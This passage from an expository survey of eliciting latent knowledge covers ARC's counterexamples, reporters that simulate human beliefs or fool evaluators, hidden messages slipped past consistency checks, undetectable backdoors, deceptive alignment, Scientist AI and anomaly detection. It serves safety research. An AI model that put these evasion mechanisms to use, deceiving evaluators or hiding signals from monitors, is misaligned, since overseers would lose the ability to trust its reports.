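A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator must compute what a person would infer from the footage, whereas the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. This advantage may grow as models grow. But a predictor might have 10¹³ nodes, and the translator might need to read a large share of them to answer even a simple question.

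Training selects the human simulator only if human-style inference is fairly easy on the training questions. Some questions make that inference hard, such as asking for the message behind an encrypted text, but they may be too hard for the direct translator as well. The builder needs questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever set of such questions, so they say this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones.

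#### Variables computed late

The predictor computes the footage last, so a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred that a robber takes the diamond. A human simulator may need the rest of the footage, in case a fake screen in front of the camera tears and reveals the robber. ARC therefore considers penalizing the reporter for all the computation that produces the activations it reads, as well as for its own computation.

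But the predictor may compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. For example, a robber might first make the camera show a safe diamond permanently, and only then decide whether to steal it. Once the robber controls the camera, it is clear that nobody will notice a theft, but not yet whether there will be one. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours this reporter over the honest one.

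This bad reporter still does some direct translation, because establishing that the diamond really is safe sometimes saves it time. Christiano and colleagues suggested that if better penalties forced every successful reporter to include a direct translator, people might use imitative generalisation to find the translator and discard the shortcuts. They thought they could plausibly improve the penalties this much, but put the chance below 50%.

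#### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, and it would produce nonsense if a different predictor used those nodes for something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with.

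A human simulator can avoid this penalty by working with only one predictor. It stores a description of the predictor it expects, checks a few details before each answer, and gives nonsense answers if they are wrong. The description adds little length if the predictor is large but simple, like a model in which a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms. In the invented example, a description of 10⁶ bits would make the simulator only 0.1% longer, leaving it far shorter than a translator of 10¹⁰ bits. One difficulty with this counterexample, which ARC recognises, is that a good predictor also has to know how the world starts out, including a great deal about human psychology, and this knowledge can't be simple. ARC doubts that this saves the strategy but says the question isn't completely settled.

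#### Inconsistent answers

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with *X*, an innocent-looking feature of the vault's actions that helps the vault tamper with the camera. When *X* is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a real defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the forecast footage shows a safe diamond about half the time. People don't understand *X* and think that tampering and a real defence each have a 1% chance.

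Whenever the footage shows a safe diamond, the human simulator treats tampering and a diamond that is really safe as equally likely explanations. Across all cases, it reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports chances of 49% and 1% for the same events, and about 0.5% for both, as expected if they are independent. The negative correlation in the human simulator's answers is a sign that it is reasoning backwards from the footage, and training can penalise that correlation.

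A bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them to remove the suspicious pattern. This requires determining whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe. Running the predictor many times would take a lot of compute, but a much smaller model might be enough. If the predictor were 10¹² times the size of the human model, a model only twice the size of the human model could reveal many human errors with negligible compute.

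ARC calls its argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". It compares the checks to a result in the theory of computation about two provers who cannot communicate. Deceiving someone who questions them separately can be far harder for them than for a single prover, because their answers must agree whatever each is asked. A reporter that has no information about which other inputs its answers will be compared with is in a similar position, and answering truthfully may be the easiest way to pass the checks.

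### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. A proposal could win if it dealt with every known counterexample, so that the breaker needed a new assumption to defeat it. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the contest attracted 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It had already considered most of the ideas, and the proposals overlapped more than it had expected.

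Two groups earned only honourable mentions. One rewarded reporters whose answers vary when the same footage could come from different events, as a direct translator's do. A human simulator can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick a story that fits the footage. The other group penalised reporters that could easily be adapted to predict human behaviour. A *deliberately obfuscated* human simulator avoids the penalty by doing the same calculation in a scrambled form that is very hard to use for anything else. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but it may still be shorter and faster than a direct translator.

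#### Reporters that are useful to another AI

The largest group of prizewinning proposals, with eighteen people named, rewards usefulness instead of variety. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. The second AI should find honest answers very helpful and random ones hard to use.

The reporter could also pass hidden messages through its choice of words, without changing what a sentence means to a person, or through its answers to questions that people can't settle. Contestants suggested restricting it to a small set of possible answers and checking that the answers agree with one another. The breaker then has to find some part of the story that the reporter can vary freely without causing a contradiction, such as what happens on the dark side of the moon, if anyone asks about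 it. A more worrying example is whether someone has tampered with the camera, because the footage doesn't settle it. The Alignment Research Center regards assuming that such a part exists as a substantial extra assumption, since it may be hard to encode much information in a story that has to stay consistent.

Researchers now train a real tool, the natural language autoencoder, in a similar way. One model, the writer, turns a model's activations into English, and a second model rebuilds the activations from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a penalty keeps the writer's word choice close to its original style, to stop it producing descriptions that help the second model but mean nothing to people. The penalty discourages obvious codes, but it protects less well against the messages ARC describes, because two ordinary sentences can mean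 the same thing to a person and still carry different signals.

#### Continuity

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people, including $20,000 to Sam Marks, whose idea was to require continuous answers. Training could penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's activations change only slightly. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, putting a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25 seconds, and so on. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames, so the footage doesn't show this happening. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, while the human simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe".

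However, small changes in the activations may represent large changes in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" to one reverses its meaning. Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly might not help, because a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can put the ball in a completely different position a few seconds later.

#### Fewer activations and compression

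Other prizewinners limited what the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses which activations to read and is penalized for each one, the counterexample is almost the same as for variables computed late. Predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. Fixing the list of activations in advance may prevent honest answers, since a predictor could store the same kind of fact in different places each time. Showing each reporter a random selection of activations fails if nearly every selection that allows direct translation also allows human simulation.

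Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, along with an anonymous contestant, proposed compressing the predictor's state. The compressed version should keep enough to answer questions but leave out the details needed to work out what people will believe. But the most compact version might encode the answers that people would give, since this discards everything that means nothing to them. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that a model could compute such an encoding, because the most direct method has to go through every possible world. The center expects the best practical compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

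#### Causal interventions

Abram Demski proposed testing whether the reporter reads the parts of the predictor that represent the facts. The trainer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer, for example from "the diamond is in the room" to "the diamond is gone". The predictor then redoes the later steps of its computation, and people judge whether the reporter's other answers make sense in the altered situation.

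A bad reporter can use one part of the predictor as a signal for these tests. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter simulates human answers. If someone alters that part, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the imagined situation and answers as a person would about that situation. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than altering the diamond's location everywhere it matters, so the search for the smallest change selects the signal.

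#### A sequence of reporters

Several contestants wanted to start with a simple predictor, for which honesty might be the easiest strategy, and update the reporter gradually as the predictor grows. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model that becomes honest early in training will stay honest. The approach works only if each update to the honest reporter is small.

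The breaker imagines a predictor that develops a second way of predicting the world. In the Game of Life, it might start by modeling whole objects and later add a method that follows individual cells. The new method may have almost no influence on the forecasts at first, but an honest reporter needs a complete translation for it as soon as it has any influence. Adding a human simulator for the new method could take fewer resources than adding that translation, and the reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

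#### Working with a model of human reasoning

In another proposal, the predictor describes the situation in human terms to an AI that reasons as people do, then uses that AI's conclusions in its own forecast. An honest description might save the predictor a lot of work, but simulating what people believe would save none, because the predictor would already have done the human-style reasoning.

A made-up description could save even more computation. The predictor might describe a room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and say that everything depends on the result. The other AI would then do that calculation, even though the description had almost nothing to do with the vault.

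#### Better evaluators and simulated worlds

Another group of proposals involves training the model on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it will extend the series to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is slightly better than any in the data but can still be fooled. Labelling each example with the evaluator's level prevents this mistake, but the model may then learn how the training data was produced and behave unpredictably when asked for a level that no real evaluator could reach.

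*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It trains a model under varying levels of oversight and then asks it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The hope is that the model can already predict fairly well what such an evaluator would want. ARC's objection applies here too, because none of the training examples comes from an ideal evaluator.

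The Alignment Research Center also rejected several simpler ideas. One was to train the reporter in a simulated world, where developers know the truth, but a reporter that is honest there might not be honest in the real world, and sufficiently realistic simulations would be very hard to build. Choosing reporters that agree with each other helps only if some of them are already honest. Rewarding answers that help people predict the footage backfires, because the human simulator already has information about how the footage turns out and can produce the explanation that fits it best in human terms. Hiding parts of the input makes human simulation harder, but the human simulator can still give the best guess that its information allows.

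### How much the counterexamples assume

The table lists the main strategies, what defeats each of them, and any doubts that ARC expressed about the counterexample.

| Strategy | What defeats it | ARC's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the vault's operator | A reporter that simulates a very thorough human | None stated |
| AI help for human understanding | Gradient descent may learn the same facts more cheaply | People doing science might be able to keep up |
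| People adopt the best world model | Ontology mismatch | People might recognise the correct translation |
| Penalise complexity | Translation becomes longer as the predictor grows | None stated |
| Penalise computation time | Human-style inference may be easy on the training questions | "Much more hope"; a clever set of questions might work |
| Penalise late variables | What people will believe may be clear before the truth is | The bad reporter may contain a direct translator |
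| Penalise working with many predictors | The reporter stores a description of a simple predictor | A realistic predictor may not be simple enough |
| Penalise inconsistency | The reporter adjusts its answers to pass the checks | "Very far from watertight" |
| Reward usefulness to another AI | Hidden messages | Needs an extra assumption once simple codes are blocked |
| Require continuity | Small changes in activations can mean large changes in the world | None stated |
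| Limit the activations read | Human belief may need fewer activations than the truth | None stated |
| Compress the predictor's state | The human's answers may be the most compact version | May take too much computation |
| Test causal interventions | The reporter responds to a hidden signal | None stated |
| Train a sequence of reporters | The predictor adds a new way of predicting | None stated |
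| Use a model of human reasoning | An invented situation gets more work out of it | None stated |

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler or faster than translating honestly. If honest translation were simple and fast in real models, a penalty on complexity or time might be enough, and many of the prizewinning ideas might work too. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center listed the features that make ELK hard, including a predictor that is far larger than the human model yet simpler to describe. It invited contestants to show that some of these features could not occur together.

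Christiano and colleagues became more optimistic despite the counterexamples. They had first thought that the central problem was finding any measure that favoured the direct translator. By the end of 2021, they thought several of their penalties could do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

If ARC had to protect a real system at short notice, it would train many reporters with different data and penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. An unexpected warning probably comes from a reporter that isn't just repeating what people would believe. This works only if training doesn't reward the reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with one another, and if at least one reporter detects each problem. ARC expected it to fail with models powerful enough to do their own optimisation.

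The idea that excited ARC most was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect relationships inside the predictor, while a human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for a story that makes sense to people. If training could distinguish these reasons, a bad reporter would gain little from making its answers more consistent. In 2021, however, ARC could not yet define a "reason" or say exactly how training should use one.

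## Can any training method guarantee an honest model?

ARC's counterexamples defeat training strategies one at a time, so they don't rule out a better one. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a result about a large class of strategies at once. A strategy that doesn't favour any particular agent among those that perform perfectly in training may produce a dishonest one, even if all the feedback was correct. Despite the title of their paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the result doesn't cover several kinds of method.

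### Training as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues use a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of variables joined by arrows, to describe training. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow into a square means that the agent can see the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. Any other arrow means that one variable influences another.

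One of their examples, an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct, uses four variables:

- *Y* is whether the code is correct.
- *D* is the agent's answer.
- *E* is the evaluator's best guess about the code.
- *U* is the reward, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise.

The truth affects the reward only through the evaluator. A human engineer can see whether ordinary code has a bug, so *E* equals *Y*. But if someone has written the code to hide a subtle bug, *Y* is latent for her and she has to guess.

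Moving from ordinary code to this adversarial code is a *distributional shift*, which changes how some of the variables behave. An agent is *robustly capable* if it adopts the best possible policy after every such shift. For example, suppose an AI is rewarded for answering weather questions correctly, and learns that its wind gauge has jammed at zero. If it is robustly capable, it will stop reporting "no wind" and estimate the wind from its other measurements. No real model adapts perfectly to everything, so the theorems describe an ideal that capable models might approach.

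### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess. More precisely, suppose the agent observes *o*, and Prₐ stands for probability according to the agent's model of the world. The answer *y* is honest if

Prₐ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Prₐ(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′.

Friedl and colleagues define honesty for plain assertions rather than probabilities, partly because language models mostly make plain assertions. Under this definition, an agent that is 51% sure the code is correct is honest if it says "correct".

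Two football referees illustrate how honesty and truthfulness can differ. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their calls that is wrong. He is honest, but he lacked the information to be truthful. The other has perfect linesmen but believes that somebody has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his belief about the linesmen is false.

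Theorem 4.1 states that the two properties coincide when neither problem arises, meaning that the agent's observations settle the value of *Y* with certainty and the agent is capable enough. The proof builds on earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent that adapts almost optimally to every shift must have learned almost the true causal model. If the agent loses at most *δ* in expected reward compared with the best policy, its probabilities are wrong by at most *kδ*, for some constant *k*. The true value of *Y* has an actual probability of 1, so the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − *kδ*. When *kδ* is below one half, the agent's best guess is the true value, so every honest answer is true.

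The theorem gives developers who want honest answers a reason to reward true ones, because doing so favours honesty even when the observations don't show which answer is true. An agent that is 70% sure the code is correct expects a reward of 0.7 for saying so and 0.3 for saying the opposite. But developers can reward true answers only where they know the truth. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward, which might not hold for a reporter whose answers determine what the vault does next.

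### Rewarding an evaluator's mistakes

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators whose mistakes the agent can learn to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer usually overlooks a certain kind of date-handling error. The agent sees such an error and is 95% sure that the code is faulty, but 90% sure that the engineer will call the code correct. It expects a reward of 0.9 for answering "correct" and only 0.1 for "faulty". A robustly capable agent always chooses the answer with the higher expected reward, so it dishonestly answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a broader version of ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

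Random mistakes don't have this effect if they are rare enough. If the engineer mislabels one snippet in ten at random, the true answer is still the best prediction of her label. Developers should therefore worry more about a few consistent errors than about a larger number of random ones.

The proof has a small gap. To show that the agent doesn't believe its own answer, the proof uses the result behind Theorem 4.1, which requires the observations to determine the truth, but Theorem 5.1 doesn't state this condition. A weaker condition is probably enough, because the agent only has to know the world well enough to tell which answer is more likely to be true.

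### When the feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all during training, but would make some in at least one situation outside it. The proof compares two goals that an agent might acquire, telling the truth and matching the evaluator:

| Code | Agent's answer | Score for telling the truth | Score for matching the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious bug, in training | "Faulty" | 1 | 1 |
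| Obvious bug, in training | "Correct" | 0 | 0 |
| Subtle bug, never in training | "Faulty" | 1 | 0 |
| Subtle bug, never in training | "Correct" | 0 | 1 |

The two goals have the same best policies throughout training. An agent that always matches the evaluator as well as possible, in training and outside it, would get a perfect training score but give the wrong answer about every subtle bug the evaluator misses. If the training strategy may produce any agent with a perfect score, it may produce this one.

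The argument applies beyond questions and answers. Friedl and colleagues first prove a general version for any two goals that agree in training but lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

### What the theorem leaves open

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the strategy is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce any of these agents. The conclusion follows quickly from this assumption. Their main contribution is to show that a dishonest agent with a perfect record exists whenever the evaluator can make mistakes outside training.

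Real training is unlikely to favour all solutions equally, since gradient descent finds some more easily than others. If it has a strong bias towards honest agents, evaluation simulators might almost never appear. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. But a developer who wants a guarantee would have to prove that this bias exists. ARC tried to create one by penalising complexity and computation time, but its counterexamples describe models for which these penalties would favour the human simulator instead.

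*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the method that varies the level of oversight and then asks for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want, also relies on a helpful bias. The paper cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that they get better at this with scale. This makes it more plausible that a model could work out what an ideal evaluator would say. But training may not lead the model to use that knowledge, because other goals could fit all the levels of oversight in the training data equally well.

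The theorem applies only to feedback on behaviour, so it also doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internals. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator may give identical answers but compute them differently, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to supply feedback on the difference. But if researchers train the interpretability tool only on cases that people can check, the original ambiguity can return, because the tool might learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true. Measuring how well such tools generalise from easy cases to hard ones therefore gives useful evidence that the theorem can't provide.

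Finally, the theorem sets aside ontology mismatch by assuming that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This assumption makes the negative result more worrying, because dishonesty remains possible even when translating between their variables is trivial. It also makes the positive result, Theorem 4.1, less reassuring, because it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if the agent has no variable that corresponds to the question.

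### Backdoors that nobody can find

A model's answers alone may not guarantee that it is honest, and cryptography sets some limits on what a developer can establish by inspecting the finished model. A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) showed how to add one to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only query the backdoored model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original.

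They also have a stronger result for a simpler type of learning, in which the learner draws a large set of random functions and then learns how much weight to give each. An attacker who controls only the random draw can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with access to the architecture, the weights and the training data. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

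No efficient inspection method can therefore be certain of finding hidden behaviour in every possible model. These backdoors need an attacker to design them, so the results don't show that ordinary training hides anything as well. The results are also about finding a backdoor without having seen a trigger, not directly about what a model knows. The vault's owner, by contrast, asks about a particular plan, and if that plan involves a faked camera, she already has the unusual input.

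ARC studied a situation closer to the owner's. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game with these steps:

1. An attacker chooses a function *f* from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces *f* with a function *f*′ that gives a different output on the trigger, but differs from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
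4. A defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*′ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the whole function. With unlimited computing power, she can win almost every time if *ε* is small enough compared with 1/*d*. Here *d* is the class's *VC dimension*, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. She predicts the output on the suspicious input many times, each time using a small random sample of the function's outputs on other inputs. Few of the samples contain any altered outputs, so most predictions should match the original function. If most disagree with the function she received, she reports a backdoor.

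With realistic computing power, this works for classes of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, but not for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing at random, even when she has both the circuit and the trigger.

This is a problem for any method meant to read every possible network from its weights alone. It is less of a problem for ELK as ARC defines it, because developers can change how they train the model and observe the training. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it could plausibly produce something obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who had the secret key used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger, and they hope that access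 to the training process might help in a similar way.

ARC's real interest was in *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to misbehave later. ARC accepts in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that the strength of the analogy limits what its theorems show. The attacker in the game must cope with a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model need not misbehave on random inputs. Defences that learn a new function are also unconvincing against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive model.

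They are more hopeful about defences that look at how a function computes its output. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and stops at a "leaf" that gives the output. If the inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a billion reaches a particular leaf that lies 30 tests deep. A change that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender can check how many tests the tree applies before it reaches an output. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Nobody has an equally simple check for neural networks.

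A more recent paper, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), shows a limit on what attackers can hide if they can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If such an attacker can teach the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it too, by repeating the attacker's training. Kaneko tested this on four language models, using one secret rule that was easy to learn and another that was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with the easy rule, and neither did better than chance with the hard one.

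An attacker therefore can't use labels alone to install a rule that is as hard to recover as a cryptographic key. But the defender needs correctly labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko doesn't claim that the defender can find them. The vault's owner has the same problem, because she has no correctly labelled examples of thefts that fool her.

### When do concepts translate?

*Natural Latents*, by Wentworth and Lorell, deals with the assumption of shared concepts that Friedl and colleagues take for granted. As well as proving that some concepts must translate between agents that make the same predictions, it describes which ones. In the simplest exact case, a concept *Λ* summarises what two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, have in common. It must meet two conditions:

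- Each thing on its own is enough to determine it, so *Λ* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).
- Once *Λ* is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ give no further information about each other.

Suppose two cameras in the vault each clearly show whether the diamond is there, and otherwise record only unrelated flicker. "The diamond is there" then meets both conditions, and an agent that predicts the footage in its own terms will have something that corresponds to it. If a thief may have faked one camera's picture, that camera no longer determines whether the diamond is there, so the exact result doesn't apply. An approximate version may still hold if faked pictures are rare, but ELK is about the cases where the picture is faked.

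Wentworth and Lorell accept that such concepts don't always exist, even approximately, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. Their work makes it more reasonable to expect a model to have counterparts of robust everyday concepts, which can be inferred from many separate parts of the world. It gives less reason to expect counterparts of facts that leave few traces.

### Scientist AI

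Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, thinks a different training objective can make a model honest. "If we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety," he told 80,000 Hours. His proposed system, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that has no goals of its own and estimates the probability that statements are true. LawZero announced a formal safety case for it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument.

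The plan begins by rewriting the training data. Direct measurements, proofs and computational results appear as facts, while almost everything else appears as something somebody said. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. Whenever the data contain "A said *x*", the model must include "*x* is true" as part of a possible explanation, so it has to estimate whether *x* is true even if nobody has ever checked.

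A user could then ask separately whether the diamond is in the room and whether a guard would say it is. A human simulator gives the same answer to both questions, so the design targets ARC's central problem.

#### What honesty means here

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if it approximates the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating them correctly on all the data. For a statement *y* in context *x*, this means the trained predictor's probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) is close to the posterior probability *Pₙ*(*y* | *x*).

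Friedl and colleagues use a different definition, which compares an answer with the agent's own beliefs. A predictor could match the ideal reasoner's answer while its hidden layers represented a conclusion that it didn't report. Bengio and colleagues state that such hidden knowledge would not violate their condition.

Their main result about accuracy is that confident errors become vanishingly rare with enough training. For example, the predictor will almost never give a statement more than a 95% chance when the ideal reasoner gives it less than 90%. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the ideal ones on nearly all the questions people will ask it. The result still allows rare questions on which the predictor is overconfident, and a planner that searches for plans the predictor approves could find them.

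Two more assumptions have to hold for the answers to mean what people think they mean. The first is that the best explanations of the data usually involve facts about the world as well as facts about what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain many reports more economically than a separate explanation for each. The second is that the model will interpret factual statements as people intend, even in fields where its data contain almost nothing but reports. Bengio and colleagues say that both assumptions need testing.

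Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. The verified facts in its data are ones people could check, so a predictor that reported informed human opinion might fit them as well as one that reported the truth. Scientist AI can avoid the theorem only if its training favors one of these predictors over the other. The argument about economical explanations is a reason to expect training to favor the truthful one, but ARC's counterexample to complexity penalties is a reason for doubt, since a model of human opinion might be simpler than a translation of the facts.

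#### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A separate safeguard withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much, so a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate that risk repeatedly and in a coordinated way. Training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so gives it no direct reason to do this. The theorem states that

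chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can calculate either number directly. To illustrate why *R* might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires 10,000 separate errors, each with a 1% probability. If the errors were independent, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a human simulator makes all its errors because it reports what people believe, and with that shared cause, 10,000 errors might be hardly less likely than one.

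The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or hazards that the ideal reasoner would miss. There is no complete algorithm yet for rewriting the data. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, but the paper's argument depends on several conditions that nobody has yet shown to hold in a working system.

Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution to ELK. When the predictor reasons at length, it has to state the intermediate claims it relies on, and training penalises it if the probabilities it gives them are inconsistent. This may expose knowledge that the model can put into words, but not knowledge that exists only in its activations. They propose testing whether the predictor distinguishes "*x* is true" from "people say *x*" by asking both kinds of question about the same claim and checking that its answers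 stay consistent under paraphrase and translation.

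## What has ARC's search for guarantees become?

ARC has moved from looking for a way to train an honest reporter to looking for algorithms that estimate from a model's weights how it will behave, above all how often it will do something disastrous. The change grew out of ARC's 2021 idea of asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, which required an account of "reasons" that a computer could work with.

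### Presuming independence

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and described its subject as an open problem central to ARC's approach to ELK. The problem is to find exact rules for *heuristic arguments*, which support an estimate without proving it. Someone making such an argument assumes quantities are independent until she learns of a connection between them, then revises her estimate. One reader of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024) described this as a way to point at part of a system and say "we are treating this as noise".

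Mathematicians have long reasoned like this. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), a critical account by a researcher who had just left ARC, uses as its central example the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs like 11 and 13 that differ by two. A number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If *N* and *N* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *N*)². Summing this over all *N* gives an infinite total, which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. The two numbers aren't quite independent, since *N* + 2 is odd whenever *N* is. Allowing for divisibility by every prime raises the estimate by about a third, but the total is still infinite.

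The same kind of argument matters for safety because tests provide so little information about rare failures. A model that fails about 0.03% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a failure, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. Over a billion uses, it would fail about 300,000 times.

Suppose a disaster happens only if two safeguards fail on the same input, and each fails on one input in 10⁵. A few million tests are enough to measure each rate fairly well. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together on one input in 10¹⁰, which would take tens of billions of tests to confirm. Then an engineer discovers that both safeguards always fail on a rare file format that makes up one input in 10⁶. This raises the estimate 10,000-fold, from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁶. The engineer could not have inferred this overlap from the two separate failure rates,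 so the estimate's accuracy depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for shared causes of failure.

ARC wants to automate that search. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a similar example with three conditions, each true of one output in a million. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate the probability that all three hold, which is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

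### Looking good for the wrong reason

ARC first planned to use heuristic arguments for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means flagging cases where a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The owner collects many cases in which the predictor forecasts a safe diamond and nobody has tampered with the camera.
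2. An algorithm finds an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal computation, of why these forecasts show a diamond.
3. When the vault proposes a new plan, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation accounts for the new forecast.
4. If it doesn't, the owner rejects the plan.

A diamond in front of a working camera normally explains the forecast, but it no longer does when a plan fakes the picture. The owner doesn't have to translate the predictor's concepts or label any faked scenes, which were the two main difficulties in 2021. But she gets only a warning instead of an answer, and a harmless novelty could also trigger it. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi's criticisms considered false alarms one of the most serious objections.

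Matolcsi also worries about explanations that refer to goals. People explain a shop's full shelves by saying that competent employees want them stocked, and a world full of agents is hard to explain any other way. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. A detector that accepted this explanation would never raise an alarm. Matolcsi says it was never clear to him how many such explanations ARC would allow.

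It is also unclear when an explanation is good enough. According to Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, ARC made the goal more concrete by choosing two tasks that good explanations should make possible: anomaly detection and *low-probability estimation* (estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in tests).

### Why should an explanation exist?

ARC relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the *no-coincidence principle*. In ARC's version, as Matolcsi describes it, every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation that, when written in the right formal language, isn't much longer than the statement. A claim about a neural network's outputs is a mathematical statement, so it should have such an explanation.

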